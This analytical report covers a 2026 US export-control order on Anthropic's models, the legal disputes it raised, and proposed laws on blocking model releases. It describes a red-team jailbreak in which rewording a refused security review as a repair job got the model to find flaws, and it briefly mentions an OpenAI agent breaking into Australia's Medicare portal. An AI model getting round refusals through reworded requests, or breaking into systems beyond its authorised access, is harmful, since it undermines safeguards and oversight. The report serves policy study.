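The two sides agree that the government wanted the model taken down and that Anthropic thought the finding was minor, but they disagree about almost everything else. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the company had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and had put its consumer product ahead of safety. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said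 export controls would have been unnecessary if the company had taken the concerns seriously. The official also said Anthropic had described its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as unreachable at a wellness retreat.

A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. By this account, the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models and offered no details of the threat. Anthropic said it never refused to fix anything. Digital Today describes three later calls with about six senior officials, in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and not a serious threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him he was making the wrong decision.

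Politics made the dispute worse. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and the company was still fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security and a former holder of two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, to review Amazon's report. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", though her politics have no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

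### What tests lay behind the order?

The best-documented test is Amazon's. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes how the researchers gave the models software with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers reworded the request as an ordinary repair job, it supplied the repairs, which required finding the flaws. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic added that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

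Moussouris argued that this was normal defensive work and not a bypass, since programmers need to find, repair and test flaws every day. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Most of them had not seen Amazon's paper, so their letter is better evidence of how much they valued the models than of what Amazon had found.

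Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight could produce the one demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Fox Business, however, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the "full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. No published evidence supports this claim, and it doesn't match what Moussouris read.

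It is less clear how much testing the government did itself. Digital Today reported that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the centre at NIST, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not name a specific test.

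The public record shows a private company's test and a reported review by the NSA, but not that a government laboratory found the danger independently before Lutnick signed the letter. During the talks that followed, the centre tested Fable 5's original safeguards and their replacement. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The centre has published no account of its own, and a safeguard can be strong overall and still have a gap. But if Anthropic reported the centre's view fairly, the official reason for the order was a weakness in safeguards that the government's own specialists thought were strong.

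The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a fear that China might obtain Mythos or copy its abilities. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cited a *Washington Post* report that the conflict began before Fable 5 came out, when Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. If the government had those worries, it might have acted regardless of what a test of Fable 5 found.

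### How the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier to monitor conversations and block requests like those in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often, which supports Moussouris's warning that any attempted repair would make the model less useful to defenders.

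On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Fortune (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government, so other developers learned little about how to avoid the same controls.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Security specialists have long scored ordinary software flaws on a common scale. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting something similar for jailbreaks, based on four questions:

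- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much human work does it take to turn the result into an attack?
- How easily can somebody find or learn the technique?

If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first question. It would probably score high on the last, because it needed only a change of wording. Officials and companies could argue about such scores more usefully than about whether a jailbreak is "serious". But the companies drafting the scale would benefit from low scores, so a government should test the scale on its own cases before adopting it.

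### Was access to the models an export?

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs an export licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

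*Bloomberg* published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China. The order covered foreign nationals from every country, and the letter didn't explain what military-intelligence use the order was meant to prevent. The letter also cited a law that fits the case better, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

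It is harder to say whether someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A model's weights are plainly technology, but an ordinary user never receives them. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it adequately.

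The government could reply that a competitor can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, which is called distillation. The essay in the Harvard Law Review counters that a skilled engineer can similarly reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as an export of this kind. Rozenshtein raised another possibility, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they help somebody build a cyberweapon. That theory might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weak basis for banning all foreigners from using the model.

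Rozenshtein judged the government's authority "plausible" three days after the order, before the letter was public. The later essay called it "novel and uncertain", which seems more accurate now that the letter's grounds are known. No court has decided the question, so the government can issue a similar order without a ruling against it. Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on 23 June but dropped its case after the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

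Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, which he said the law didn't require. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, so shutting down a product worldwide involved fewer checks than considering a single shipment.

### A voluntary request to OpenAI

Less than two weeks after the order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI, which had been showing the model to officials for about a month, agreed and first released it to around 20 companies.

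The general release followed on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he praised the government's technical ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This may be the most important case so far of a developer altering a model after American government testing. But Altman didn't say what the changes were, so outsiders can't tell whether they fixed a serious fault.

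A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted" in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). This was legally correct, because Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing. But OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's models were still offline, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary process. Because Kessler can close a company's foreign markets overnight, companies have only a limited choice about whether to follow it.

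### What the law allowed in December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute still had no legal power over developers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which might let ministers demand some tests, was still before Parliament.

France has the strongest rules of the three countries because the EU's AI Act applies there. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

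The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate the model itself, with independent experts if it wishes. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. INESIA can contribute expertise, but it can't give these orders.

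Under the act, a developer can put a model on the market after carrying out its own assessment, without the Commission's approval, so the Commission will usually intervene after people have begun to use the model. This arrangement is reasonable for a model that runs on the company's servers, but poor for an open-weight model because nobody can recall the weights after release.

Three US states, New York, California and Illinois, have gone further than Congress. In November 2026, the trade publication The Paypers described New York's RAISE Act and compared it with California's law. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote about the Illinois law in July.

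| Law | Takes effect | Main duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, from 2028 |

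New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of one year's revenue, and damage to the company's reputation will probably matter more. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, which should make it harder for a company to publish a careful framework and then ignore it. All three laws work mainly by making companies disclose what they do. They give officials little power to stop the release of a new model that a government test has found dangerous.

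### Bills in Congress

In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give the federal government an explicit power to block models it judged unsafe. Developers would also have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would cover only the most advanced models and would override state AI laws.

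*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from Reuters, which attributed them to people involved in the talks. The senators had not published a text. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts on verifying and testing their models.

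Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in private, and *Politico* published it on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates complained that the bill was weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would rewrite it.

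The two drafts differ mainly in who has to go to court. In the Senate draft, as reported, the government blocks the model and the company has to sue to release it. In Anthropic's draft, the company can release the model unless the government first wins in court. This difference matters a great deal when a case takes months and a new model stays at the frontier for about as long.

The word "imminent" could matter even more. A test can show that a model is able to take over a company's network, but not that somebody is about to use it that way. Evidence of an imminent attack would usually appear only after the model's release, when blocking it would be less useful. A judge who read the standard strictly might therefore reject the kind of evidence government testers produce. The same standard would probably have stopped the June order against Anthropic, which is presumably one reason it appeals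 to the company.

Overriding the state laws would be a loss if Congress did so without replacing them with anything as specific. A federal power to block a model would help in the rare case where officials find a grave danger, but the public learns about a company's ordinary conduct from incident reports and audits.

### Should a government be able to block a release?

The argument for such a power is that a private warning works only if the company agrees with it, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has strong reasons not to. The company is also likely to underestimate the harm from a cyberattack or an engineered disease, because other people would bear most of it. No one can take an open-weight model out of circulation after its release, so a government can only stop it beforehand.

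Some developers accept that a government should be able to block a model. Days before the June order, Amodei had written that it should have this power if outside assessment found "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated the point on the night it shut down Fable 5, even though it then had good reason to argue the opposite. It asked for a process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

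Opponents of a permanent power can point to the same episode. The government acted within about a day on a report from a company that was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. It withdrew a tool that defenders were using, while similar abilities remained available in models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. R Street Institute adds that the order did not stop an American from asking the model a question and sending the answer abroad. With a permanent power, the government could act this way more often. Companies might also be less willing to invite testers, since any jailbreak the testers found could lead to the product being shut down.

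Some simple arithmetic helps to show where the two sides really differ. Suppose that wrongly holding back a safe model costs C and that releasing a dangerous one costs H. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, a hold is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H)

With invented figures of $1 billion for C and $50 billion for H, the hold is worthwhile if p is above about 2%. Testers can seldom be 98% sure that a frontier model is safe, so on these figures a cautious government would hold back nearly all frontier models. But H should include only the harm that this model adds. If criminals could do 95% of the same damage with models they already have, H falls to $2.5 billion and the threshold rises to about 29%.

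Much of the dispute over Fable 5 was therefore about H. The administration thought the jailbreak unlocked abilities that no other model had, while Anthropic and the security experts said other models could do the same. A law could require the testers to check this before anyone orders a block, by running the same tasks on the models already available. Anthropic's comparison covered eight models and used tasks Amazon had already written, so a well-prepared laboratory could probably have done much of it over a weekend.

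That points towards a short, temporary hold. The government could stop a release for a few weeks after a serious finding, but it would have to publish its general reasons and persuade a court if it wanted longer. A mistake would then delay a product by weeks rather than keep it off the market for good. Companies would still object, because a few weeks is a long time in this industry, and the 18 days that Anthropic lost were expensive. But Anthropic lost those days with no published standard and no settled way to appeal. The Commerce Department has already shown that it can remove a model from the market, so Congress would be replacing an improvised power to block with a defined one.

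A block on releases would also not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. To include them, a law would have to apply as soon as a developer uses a model internally, and officials would need a way to find out about that use.
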